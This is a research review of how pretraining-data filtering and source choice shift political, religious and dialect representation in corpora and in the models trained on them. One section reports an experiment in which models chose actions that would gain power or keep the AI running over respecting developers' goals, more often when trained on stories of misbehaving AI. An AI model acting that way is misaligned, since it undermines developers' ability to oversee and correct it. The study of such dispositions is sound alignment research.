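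Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They were prompted to consider partisan vocabulary, policy positions and which sides of an issue the document covered. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the document received the other model's label. If one labelled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, it received Gemma's label.

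| Corpus | Documents analysed | Left | Right | Left-leaning per right-leaning | Right-leaning share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 36% |
| Dolmino 3 | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 38% |
| RefinedWeb | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 31% |
| The Pile | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 28% |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all four corpora, though about 95% of documents are neither. The skew is smallest in the two Olmo corpora, which Ceron and colleagues consider more curated. This is some evidence against the idea that heavier filtering makes a corpus more left-leaning, but the corpora also differ in sources and dates.

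On 2,923 human-labelled news articles, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true leftward skew could be larger. But because most web pages are neutral, even a low rate of false alarms matters. If the classifier wrongly labels 1% of neutral documents as left-leaning, correcting for that lowers Dolma 3's left-to-right ratio from 1.77 to about 1.3, while the same error rate in the other direction would raise the corrected ratio to about 3.1. The test sets contained news articles and documents chosen for their closeness to policy questions, so they don't measure how often the classifier mislabels ordinary pages.

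The team also counted articles from 94 American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the matched articles in the three corpora that record web addresses. This is weaker support than it seems, because 74 of the 94 outlets were left-leaning. The team also counted only articles that the classifier had already labelled left or right.

### Eight policies

A left or right label does not say what a document supports. For that, Ceron and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini judge whether documents supported or opposed eight broad policies. They scored each corpus on each policy as

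$$\text{stance} = \frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. RefinedWeb had 658 documents for a larger welfare state and 310 against, which gives 0.36. The table gives the scores that follow from the published counts for RefinedWeb and the Pile.

| Policy | Side that supports it | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | Left | 0.59 | 0.54 |
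| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | Left | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Larger welfare state | Left | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy (trade, alliances) | Left | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | Right | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | Right | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Restrictive financial policy (budget cuts) | Right | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | Right | −0.49 | −0.47 |

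To test the stance classifier, two people labelled 200 documents from Dolma. They agreed closely on environmental protection (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement) but much less on budget cuts (0.48). Averaged over the policies, the classifier's precision was 0.78 and its recall 0.84. On three of the eight policies, fewer than 30 test documents contained a stance, so the classifier's accuracy on any single policy is uncertain.

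### What a correlation of 0.96 can hide

Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation has only a limited effect on a corpus's overall political orientation, based on an average correlation of 0.96 between corpora. Their conclusion is well supported for the direction of political views, since all four corpora lean the same way on every policy even though different teams built them with different filters.

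The 0.96 correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because it rests on only eight points, one for each policy, and they fall into two groups. A hypothetical corpus that scored 1 on the four policies the left supports and −1 on the four the right supports would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb and 0.90 with the Pile, even though its scores would contain no information beyond "leans left". Two corpora can therefore be highly correlated just because they share a general lean.

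Correlation also doesn't measure how strongly a corpus leans. Suppose that, among documents that take a side on a larger welfare state, a filter cut the share in favor from 80% to 65%, which halves the score from 0.6 to 0.3. If the filter halved all the other scores too, the correlation between the scores before and after filtering would be exactly 1.

Ceron and colleagues tested for differences in strength. The Pile and RefinedWeb each differed significantly from both Olmo corpora on foreign policy and free markets, but no two of these corpora differed significantly on law and order or budget cuts. The team concludes that curation may keep the direction while changing the strength.

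The larger problem is that they compared four corpora that had already been curated, and never compared a raw crawl with its own filtered version. RefinedWeb and much of Dolma 3 both come from Common Crawl, so they should be alike whatever the filters do. Dolmino 3 is a different mixture with a lot of synthetic text, not a filtered copy of Dolma 3. A filter that kept left-leaning documents at 78% of the rate for right-leaning ones would lower the left-to-right ratio from 2.27 to 1.77. RefinedWeb and Dolma 3 differ by that amount, but nobody knows whether a filter caused the difference.

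The missing comparison would take little computing time. Labelling 100,000 documents by political leaning took the team about a day on one graphics processor, so labelling 200,000 documents from each side of a filter would take about four days. For languages other than English, Penedo and colleagues have published the pre-filtering version of FineWeb2, so researchers would not need to rebuild a pipeline. They would first have to check that the classifier works in another language and on another country's politics, since its prompt defines left and right by the American parties.

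Ceron and colleagues clustered samples of left- and right-leaning documents and listed the 20 most common topics on each side. In Dolma 3, the two lists shared 16 topics, including elections, climate change and policing. The four topics only on the left's list were about race, gender, LGBTQ people and affordable housing, while the four only on the right's were about internet regulation, markets, taxes and Christianity. Changing the weight of religion or economics in the domain mixture is therefore likely to change the political balance as well, though most of the dispute is within topics that both sides write about.

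### From corpus to model

Ceron and colleagues then compared each corpus's eight scores with the answers of the model trained on it. The table covers the models before post-training.

| Model | Corpus | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Falcon2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

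The published average of 0.88 also includes three comparisons from Olmo 3's post-training, which has fewer political documents, but these are more strongly skewed. Without those comparisons, the average is 0.84. Pythia's result is not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many unusable answers. Pythia also leaned slightly towards restricting migration, while the Pile leans slightly against restricting it.

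These correlations have the same weakness as those between corpora. A model that favoured the left on everything would match any of the four quite well. The correlations also don't show that a model's answers reflect its own corpus rather than another. Dolma 3's scores correlate at 0.956 with RefinedWeb's, and Olmo 3's answers correlate at 0.92 with Dolma 3's scores, so Olmo 3's answers must correlate at 0.76 or higher with the scores of RefinedWeb, the corpus behind a different model. These corpora barely disagree, and researchers need ones that do to learn which differences in data matter.

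The left-right scale also leaves out the reasons for a position. The Atlanta church's post would probably count as left-leaning because the church wants the law to restrain lenders. The post's argument from Leviticus would not affect its score on any of the eight policies.

### Christians, atheists and church websites

*AboutMe* has the best before-and-after figures on religion. One of its 50 groups of websites, whose most typical words were "god", "church" and "christ", made up 1.7% of all the sites. In the simulation that kept only the highest-scoring 10% of pages, three of the filters clearly favoured this group.

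| Filter | Church sites' pages kept | Church sites' share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| English identifier (fastText) | 21% | 3.6% |
| Perplexity under a Wikipedia model | 19% | 3.3% |
| Classifier, pages Wikipedia cites as reference | 14% | 2.4% |

With the other three quality classifiers, church sites were in neither the ten most-kept groups nor the ten most-removed. The rule-based filter removed between 22% and 32% of their pages, which is also roughly average. So these filters show no general tendency to remove Christian websites, which fits the finding that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fasttext both raised religion's share.

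The results for people who state their beliefs are more mixed. The English identifier kept 32% of pages by self-described Christians and 28% of pages by atheists. The two classifiers that use Reddit links as examples of good text kept 32% and 31% of atheists' pages. Atheists were among the ten roles that each of these classifiers kept at the highest rates, and no religious role was in either top ten. The sample included only about 1,000 atheists, compared with about 8,000 Christians, and the figures don't show what the pages discussed, so an atheist's page may have scored well because it was about software.

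The evidence is also nearly all about Christianity. The published lists include only the roles at the extremes, and none of these is Muslim, Jewish, Hindu or Buddhist. Pages from mosques and temples may be in the "god, church" group or spread across other groups.

The choice of sources also affects how a corpus describes religious and ethnic groups. Dodge and colleagues found that the text in C4 was more positive around the word "Jewish" than around "Arab", by 7.5 percentage points across the corpus and 4.5 points in New York Times articles. Al Jazeera articles had no gap. A developer who kept one outlet and dropped the other would change how the training text describes both groups, even if each group were mentioned just as often.

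### Scripture, refrains and spoken traditions

Church websites mostly contain service times, staff pages and announcements, so their retention rate is a poor guide to what happens to scripture or liturgy. None of the audits described so far counted scripture, sermons, written-down oral stories or non-Western ethical writing before and after filtering or deduplication. The published rules do allow some predictions about these texts.

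One rule that *AboutMe* tested removes a page if repeated five-word sequences make up more than 15% of its characters. In the King James Version, all 26 verses of Psalm 136 end with "for his mercy endureth for ever". This refrain makes up about 44% of the psalm's words, so the rule would remove a page containing only the psalm. Adding roughly 700 words of commentary would bring the refrain below the limit, and the page could pass. The rule would then favour writing about the psalm over the text that people recite. Many litanies, chants and spoken epics have similar refrains, though a site that prints several texts on one page might dilute the repetition enough to keep them.

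Another rule removes pages of fewer than 50 words, which would include many proverbs and short prayers posted on their own. Neither rule is aimed at religion, and they removed far more shopping pages than religious ones. A developer could exempt sacred or traditional texts, as the Meituan team exempted mathematics and code from its cleaning rules.

Some developers remove religious text on purpose. *Suri* (2024) describes a dataset for teaching models to follow instructions when writing long texts, built partly from RedPajama-v2. Its creators saw a lot of news and religion in that source and wanted more variety, so they excluded every article in which more than 0.05% of the words were in a religious dictionary. Articles had to be between 2,048 and 5,024 words long, and two dictionary words would rule out one of 3,000 words. If the dictionary includes "church" and "prayer", this rule would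 exclude many biographies, local histories and accounts of funerals along with sermons.

### When the Bible is most of the data

Bible and Wikipedia sites supply more than half of the documents in most of FineWeb2's language collections. Penedo and colleagues attribute this both to the shortage of online text in small languages and to the text used to train language identifiers. For many languages, the only clean examples available to the identifier's developers were from the Bible. An identifier trained on them may recognise a gospel more reliably than a folk tale or a chat about the harvest in the same language.

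FineWeb2's quality filters may add to this. Penedo and colleagues set most of the filter thresholds using Wikipedia in each language. For languages without a Wikipedia, they used the language identifier's training text, which is often biblical. They set some thresholds so that exactly 10% of this reference text would fail. If the reference text is mostly scripture in full sentences, a transcribed song with short, unpunctuated lines may fall outside the thresholds. The team did not test this or report how much non-biblical text each step removed.

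A model could learn a community's language mostly from a text that outsiders translated to convert that community. *Modeling the Sacred* (Hutchinson, 2024) makes this point about translated scripture in general, and argues that researchers should consider where such texts came from and what those communities think. Some communities may not want their texts in the data at all. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023) describes speech models trained on readings of the New Testament. Christian ethicists told the team that most Christians would not object to this use, but the paper warns that this is not true of every religion's texts.

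The team also looked for religious bias in the output of their speech recognition models and found only slightly more than in models trained on other material. This is only mildly reassuring about chatbots that learned a language from the Bible, because they have many more chances to express a moral view than a speech recogniser, which writes down what someone else says.

### Moral vocabulary

Researchers could also look for moral language. Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into five kinds: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (or sanctity). Daffara and colleagues describe a published dictionary that links words to each kind, so a program could count those words before and after a filter is applied. The counts would be rough. They note that values are hard to spot in text because they are abstract. A word count can also include an advertisement for pure honey under purity.

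The closest existing evidence is about models rather than the corpora themselves. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models represent all five moral foundations separately before any post-training, with authority represented most strongly and loyalty least. Curated text evidently still contains enough moral language for a model to distinguish the five. But a model might learn to do this from a small fraction of its data, so the finding puts no useful limit on how much moral language a filter removed. A model could also recognise a concern with authority without knowing how a Confucian scholar and a Catholic bishop would argue about it.

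### Religion missing from answers

Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, studied whether models leave religion out when answering everyday ethical questions that do not mention it, such as "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" Most of the questions came from real ChatGPT conversations, and others came from religious organisations and the team. In a survey, 1,125 Americans rated whether they expected a religious element in answers to 343 of the questions. The team then put 150 of them to 27 models. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave an answer full marks if it mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader.

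In every category, the models brought up religion less often than people expected. They were more likely to mention it on abstract questions about death or meaning than on questions about grief, marriage, addiction or family conflict.

The team chose the 150 questions on which models and people differed most, which guaranteed a gap. The gap would be smaller across all 343 questions. The scoring, however, makes the gap look smaller than it is, because it counted meditation as a religious practice, so a model could earn full marks for purely secular advice about stress. The survey also measured what Americans expect, which may be quite different from what people in Japan or Nigeria expect.

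The study examines models' answers and does not trace the omission to any step in curation. A model may be able to describe religious teaching on forgiveness in detail and still not mention it unless asked. Wingate and colleagues suggest that the cause may be post-training and safety policies that favour therapeutic or procedural advice. Curation could also explain the difference between abstract and practical questions, if it kept encyclopedia articles on the afterlife but removed people's accounts of how their faith helped them through a divorce. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask the same questions of models trained on differently filtered data, before and after post-training.

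## Experiments that change the data and measure the model

The correlations that Ceron and colleagues found between corpora and models can't show that changing a corpus would change the model. For that, researchers have to train models that differ only in their data. Several teams have done so, but they measured three different outcomes:

- **Knowledge of a group.** Can the model say what Baptists have taught about lending at interest?
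- **Performance for its members.** Does the model answer a question about a payday loan as well in AAL as in WME?
- **Agreement with its values.** When a user asks whether the law should cap interest, does the model tend to answer as the Atlanta church would?

A model trained on many hostile studies of Baptists could know a great deal about them but share few of their views. Most of the experiments measure knowledge or performance rather than the values a model absorbs.

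### Filters, knowledge and performance

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and the Pile. They filtered C4 with a quality classifier that Google had used for earlier models, and separately with the Perspective API, a tool that scores text for insults, threats and profanity. They then trained each model further on question answering. The table gives the change in average score relative to a model trained on all of C4.

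| Pages removed | Data kept | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality, lenient cut-off | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest quality, strict cut-off | 46% | +0.7% |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1% |
| Most toxic, lenient cut-off | 98% | +0.2% |
| Most toxic, strict cut-off | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |

Some losses don't show in the averages. Every quality cut-off lowered scores on questions about books, by 2.2% to 6.7%. Toxicity filtering made the models less likely to write toxic text but also worse at recognising it. The models that recognised it best had trained on data from which the least toxic pages had been removed. A moderation tool built on a model trained on heavily filtered data might therefore give less protection to the people abusive posts target.

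Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity filtering may have lowered the question-answering scores partly because it left less training data. Training a model on C4 with 39% of its pages removed at random would have shown how much of the drop came from having less data.

They also removed one source at a time from the Pile. Removing academic papers (13% of the data) raised scores on academic questions by 2.2%, while removing Common Crawl (27%) lowered them by 5.9%. They suspect that web pages and books already cover much of what the papers contain. By the same reasoning, if a filter removed a religious tradition's own websites, a model might still learn about the tradition, but from other people's descriptions.

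Language filters have a clearer effect on knowledge. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained SigLIP models, close relatives of CLIP, on 10 billion picture-caption pairs each. One version of the data had only English captions, another had captions in all languages, and a third had the same worldwide pictures with the captions translated into English. They trained three models on each version with different random seeds to check whether the differences exceeded chance.

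| Test | English captions only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks (GLDv2) | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |

An English-only model mistook Iran's Milad Tower for Canada's CN Tower. A developer who looked only at ImageNet would still choose the English filter. The results held when Pouget and colleagues also removed about 60% of the pairs with a quality filter they had trained on worldwide data.

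With translated captions, the average score on household objects rose by only 1.4 points, but the gap between the richest and poorest homes shrank from 32.5 points to 27.4. An average like MetaCLIP 2's could hide such a change. In this experiment, the English filter reduced both knowledge of distant places and performance for poorer people. The team did not measure values, and they say comparing countries and incomes doesn't capture everything "culture" means.

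*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways to reduce toxicity in GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI model from 2019 with about 350 million parameters. Only one changed the training data, by training the model further on online comments that annotators had rated as nontoxic. To compare the effect across dialects, the team then measured perplexity on nontoxic tweets in AAL and equivalent tweets in WME. Perplexity rose for both, but more for AAL. It also rose more for tweets that mentioned identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

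Xu and colleagues trace this to the labels. Annotators who don't know AAL often mistake it for toxic language, and many truly toxic comments are about minorities, so a set of "nontoxic" comments contains little AAL and few mentions of minorities. When the team gave the model the first half of a tweet to continue, crowdworkers judged its continuations off topic more often if the tweet was in AAL.

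The study's largest effect came from a method that made perplexity on AAL almost 400 times as high as on WME, up from about three times. But that method adjusts the model's word choices as it writes, so the result is not evidence about curation. Even the result for further training is hard to interpret exactly, because tweets differ from comments, and AAL tweets may differ from them more than WME tweets do. Training another copy of GPT-2 on randomly chosen comments would separate the effect of the toxicity labels from the effect of the change in genre.

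### Partisan text and state-scripted news

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested political views directly in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They trained copies of two existing models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and the same three kinds of Reddit posts. Before training, they removed posts that a classifier marked as hateful.

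The researchers scored the models with the political compass test, which has 62 statements and gives a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right). RoBERTa fills in missing words, so they gave it each statement followed by a sentence with the verb missing, then compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a response to each statement, and another model judged whether the response agreed with the statement.

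The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest change highlighted in the paper came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most changes were much smaller.

| Text used to train RoBERTa further | Average change in social score | Average change in economic score |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.90 |
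| News | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Training RoBERTa for longer and on more partisan text did not push it to the extremes. The effects were modest for such one-sided data, and a shift of 0.6 on a 20-point scale might disappear if the questions were worded differently.

The shifts also affected performance when Feng and colleagues trained the RoBERTa copies to detect hate speech. The copy trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 on hate speech against Black people and 87.8 on hate speech against Christians. The copy trained on right-leaning news scored 88.8 and 89.6. A political tilt in the data can thus slightly change how well a model detects hate speech against different groups, even if nobody asks it a political question.

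Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, used a larger model and better controls. Their data included more than 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that they could trace to scripts written by the government. They started with Llama 2, an open model from Meta, in its version with 13 billion parameters. It had seen very little Chinese. They trained copies on up to 64,000 Chinese documents of one of three kinds:

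- articles scripted by the government;
- other state-controlled news, matched to the scripted articles by topic and date;
- ordinary Chinese web pages.

They then trained every copy on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions, and asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the government than the answer from a copy that had received only the instruction training. If the Chinese text had no effect, a copy trained on it would give the more favourable answer about half the time.

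After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the copy's answer was the more favourable one almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. When the team asked whether China is an autocracy, the copy trained on ordinary web pages said it is, while the copy trained on scripted articles called China a democratic country.

The matched news makes this better evidence than a simple before-and-after test because it rules out the possibility that any Chinese news about the same events would have had the full effect. But the percentage does not measure the size of the change, since a slightly warmer answer counts as much as a complete reversal. Llama 2's training data also contained so little Chinese that a few thousand articles probably had more influence than they would in a model trained on a lot of Chinese.

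The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages with similar characters, such as Japanese, but it also reached English. A developer who tests a multilingual model only in English could miss much of a political shift caused by data in another language.

State-scripted text is common enough for curation to matter. Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, a cleaned and deduplicated web corpus, for long passages shared with scripted articles or with articles on a government-approved news app. They found such passages in 1.64% of its Chinese documents, and in up to 24% of those that mentioned certain leaders or institutions. In a wider count, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

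Removing this text would be difficult. Only 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of them. Even after deduplication, the corpus contained 3.1 million matching documents. Many newspapers print the same script, but the text around it probably made the pages different enough to be kept. Semantic deduplication might remove more of them, but it might also remove independent reports on the same events.

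### Text about AI, from the start of training

Feng's and Waight's teams both started with a model that was already trained. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, which is closer to how curated data is used. They tested whether training a model on text about misbehaving AI systems makes it more likely to choose misbehaviour.

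The team trained each model on 500 billion tokens of filtered web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality and longer documents. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove text about AI and about menacing non-human intelligences. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the web text, which they replaced by repeating other documents to keep the total the same. For two other models, they did not apply the blocklist and added synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction, in which AI systems behaved badly or well. These made up about 1% of the tokens.

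They then described situations to the models, such as an AI designing its successor, and offered two actions in each. One respected the developers' goals, and the other might give the AI more power or keep it running. The table shows how often each model chose the second action.

| Training data | Questions with matching synthetic documents | Questions without them |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
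| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the most relevant to curation. A filter shifted a model's answers to questions about right conduct by 14 to 18 points, but lowered its average score on seven standard tests only from 0.49 to 0.48.

The reason the answers changed is less clear. Tice and colleagues point out that the filtered model was trained on little text about AI systems in high-stakes situations and probably hadn't learned the arguments for deception. It may have chosen the cooperative action because it hadn't learned what makes the alternative appealing. Random guessing would have produced about 50%, so the model wasn't simply guessing.

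The added stories had a larger effect than ordinary text could, because no web corpus matches a test so closely. For every question in the first column, the team wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind, each showing an AI making the relevant choice in a similar situation. The good stories also changed answers to questions for which the team had written no documents, so the model learned something general from them. The bad stories did not have this wider effect.

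The team gave all four models the same post-training and tested them again. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the good stories. But the model trained on the bad stories now behaved better than the unfiltered one, so a shift during pretraining can either last through post-training or reverse.

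Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, because each took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. They varied the wording and order of the questions, but that doesn't show how much two models trained on the same data would differ. The drop from 45% to 9% is almost certainly too large to be explained by such differences, but the rise from 45% to 51% may not be.

They also cite studies from 2025 in which including toxic text in pretraining made the final model safer, because it could then learn what to avoid. That fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that models trained without toxic text were worse at recognising it. Other work they cite found that rigorous filtering can leave a model ignorant of a chosen technical subject. So a filter may remove knowledge without producing the behaviour its designers wanted.

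### How much data, and how late

Curation usually changes a corpus less than these experiments did. A filter that shifted RefinedWeb's balance of left- and right-leaning documents to match Dolma 3's would raise the right-leaning share from 31% to 36%. Feng and colleagues trained their models further on only left-leaning or only right-leaning text, yet most political scores moved by just a point or two. Unless large models respond much more strongly than theirs did, a five-percentage-point change in share should have little effect on general political lean. The effect could be larger on a narrow issue where a few thousand documents are most of what the model reads about it.

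The order of the training data also matters, because models tend to forget what they learned early as they train on new material. Waight and colleagues warn that they trained their model on the state news last. The same articles might have changed its answers less if they had been scattered through pretraining.

The SigLIP experiments allow a rough estimate of this effect for knowledge. Pouget and colleagues trained some models on worldwide pictures and then on English-only pictures, and others in the reverse order.

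| Training order | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English throughout | 43.8% | 70.4% |
| Worldwide, then English for the last sixth | 45.9% | 70.3% |
| English, then worldwide for the last sixth | 46.2% | 68.5% |
| English, then worldwide for the last third | 49.2% | 68.4% |
| Worldwide throughout | 49.5% | 68.2% |

Using English pictures for the last sixth of training erased nearly two-thirds of the advantage in landmark recognition that a model gets from worldwide pictures. Using worldwide pictures for the last third of training repaired almost all the damage done by the English filter. Pouget and colleagues still recommend ending with English pictures, because the model keeps some of its knowledge of landmarks without lowering performance on ImageNet.

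Tice and colleagues found something similar for behaviour. They added stories of good AI behaviour to only the last 1% of a model's training before post-training, which took about a tenth as much synthetic text as adding them throughout. After post-training, that model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on such stories throughout.

These results suggest that auditors should look especially closely at the small, heavily selected corpora that developers use near the end of pretraining, such as Dolmino 3. Filtering out most religious testimony from the last 100 billion tokens might matter more than filtering out the same amount from the first trillion.

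Early data can still have lasting effects. Longpre and colleagues trained models on versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then trained them further on examples from the same year as each test. Each year of mismatch between the pretraining data and the test lowered scores by about 0.4 points on average, compared with about 2.8 points for each year of mismatch between the later examples and the test.

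### A matched test of deduplication and balancing

None of these experiments varied semantic deduplication or cluster balancing, and the FairDeDup study tested deduplication only on image-text models. An experiment that varied these methods in language model training data would be affordable.

It would start with one crawl, already cleaned of spam, exact copies and near-copies. Suppose this leaves 200 billion tokens and each model trains on 100 billion. The researchers would choose those tokens in five ways:

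| Version | Choice of 100 billion tokens | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Documents removed at random | Shows the effect of having less text |
| Deduplicated | SemDeDup, with a threshold that keeps half the tokens | Tests semantic deduplication |
| Balanced | A cap on large clusters | Tests cluster balancing |
| Topic-matched | Random documents, in the deduplicated version's topic proportions | Separates changes in topic from changes within topics |
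| Tilted | Random documents, after removing half of those that support certain policies | Shows whether the tests can detect a known change in opinion |

The tilted version tests whether the experiment can detect the effect of a large change in the data. In RefinedWeb, for example, removing half the documents that support a larger welfare state would lower the corpus's stance score on that policy from 0.36 to 0.03. If the models' answers didn't change even then, finding no effect from deduplication would be weak evidence that it has none.

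Before training, the researchers would label samples from each version by dialect, political stance and religious tradition. They could then compare the change in the data with the change in the model, policy by policy:

$$\Delta m_p = a + b\,\Delta d_p$$

Here $\Delta d_p$ is the difference in stance on policy p between two corpora, such as the deduplicated and random ones, and $\Delta m_p$ is the difference in stance between the models trained on them. The slope b measures how much a model's stance changes per unit change in its corpus's stance. If deduplication lowered support for welfare by 0.20 in the corpus and by 0.05 in the model, and other policies followed the same pattern, b would be 0.25. Using differences removes the leftward lean that the corpora share, a lean that made the correlations reported by Ceron and colleagues hard to interpret.

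Each version needs several models with different random seeds. If σ is the standard deviation in stance among models trained on the same version, and n is the number of models per version, the standard error of the difference between two versions is

$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

If σ is 0.05 on the scale from −1 to 1, a difference would have to reach about 0.11 to be statistically significant at the 5% level with three models per version, or about 0.07 with five. With only one model per version, the researchers could not estimate σ.

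Training five models for each of five versions makes 25 models. If processor time is proportional to parameters times tokens, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens would take about 800 processor hours at the rate Tice and colleagues report. All 25 would take about 20,000 hours, which is about as much as one of their models.

However, small models answer political questions poorly. Researchers could also measure their perplexity on pairs of posts for and against the same policy, which doesn't require the models to follow instructions. They could then repeat the most informative comparison with a larger model.

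The tests should cover all three outcomes. The researchers could test knowledge by asking the model what different traditions teach about debt, marriage or punishment. They could test performance by asking the same practical questions in AAL and WME, and by measuring perplexity on new writing by people from each group. They could test agreement with the 239 policy statements in many wordings, along with everyday moral questions on which religious traditions differ.

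They would run these tests on every model, apply identical post-training, and run them again to see which differences last.

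## What post-training keeps, amplifies or hides

Few people use base models, which have had only pretraining. Most use models that have also gone through post-training, so curating pretraining data affects them only if its effects survive post-training. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the effect of stories about well-behaved AI systems survived, while the effect of stories about badly behaved ones reversed. Researchers disagree about whether base models even have a consistent political lean.

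### Two kinds of post-training

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good responses. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but from far less text than in pretraining. In preference optimization, developers train the model on pairs of responses to the same request, so that it becomes more likely to produce responses like the one marked as better. Some first train a reward model, which scores responses the way a human judge might. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the model directly on the pairs.

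Preference optimization usually also penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that such training approximates:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to request x, r is the reward for that response, β sets how much the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

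Suppose a model, when asked whether the law should cap interest on payday loans, says yes 60% of the time, says no 20%, and sets out both sides 20%. If β is 1 and balanced answers earn 2 points more than the others, training multiplies their probability by about 7.4 before rescaling. The model then gives a balanced answer 65% of the time, says yes 26%, and says no 9%. It looks much more neutral, but when it takes a side, it still says yes three times as often as no.

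### Are base models neutral?

Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models, ten times each. On most tests, most of the models scored left of centre. On the political compass test, they averaged −3.7 on the economic scale and −4.2 on the social one. Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 series scored close to neutral. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, cite this result as a sign that political preferences form during fine-tuning. Ceron and colleagues, by contrast, found that most base models already lean the same way as post-trained ones.

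Rozado calls the result for base models inconclusive. On average, 42% of their answers were invalid, compared with 11% for the chat models. When Rozado checked the program that interpreted the answers, its readings matched his own for 93% of the chat models' answers but only 56% of the base models'. Errors like these tend to pull a score towards the centre. If a base model's true score were −4 but only 30% of its recorded answers reflected it, with the rest effectively random, it would score about −1.2.

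Fixed answering habits can have the same effect. A model that always disagrees would score as exactly centrist on a test with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing statements. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that an OLMo base model answered "no" to all 1,222 political questions. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that three base models picked the first option on at least 94.9% of survey questions.

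Ceron and colleagues averaged thousands of answers per statement, which makes a weak lean easier to detect. Even so, the base versions of Olmo 3 and Falcon2 had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight policies, and Pythia had none on four. Every version of Olmo 3, before and after post-training, leaned in the same direction, but some leaned more strongly than others.

A base model can also look neutral on average because it takes different sides in different texts. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 sentence openings to the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", but also wrote that Medicare for All would be a disaster. The post-trained version described issues neutrally or listed arguments on both sides.

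Tam also measured the models' internal activity along a direction that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democrats. The standard deviation of these scores across the 84 openings fell from 0.235 in the base model to 0.07 after post-training. Tam concludes that post-training hides partisan content without removing it. The result comes from one small model, so it is weak evidence for a general claim. Tam found the direction using the post-trained version, so the base model's scores can't be read as left or right.

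Tam suggests that other studies may find a left-wing lean because their tests force models to choose. This is a fair objection to treating a forced answer as the model's usual behaviour, but users do ask yes-or-no questions, and a model that completes tasks by itself often has to pick an option. In the lending example, a forced choice would reveal a real three-to-one preference.

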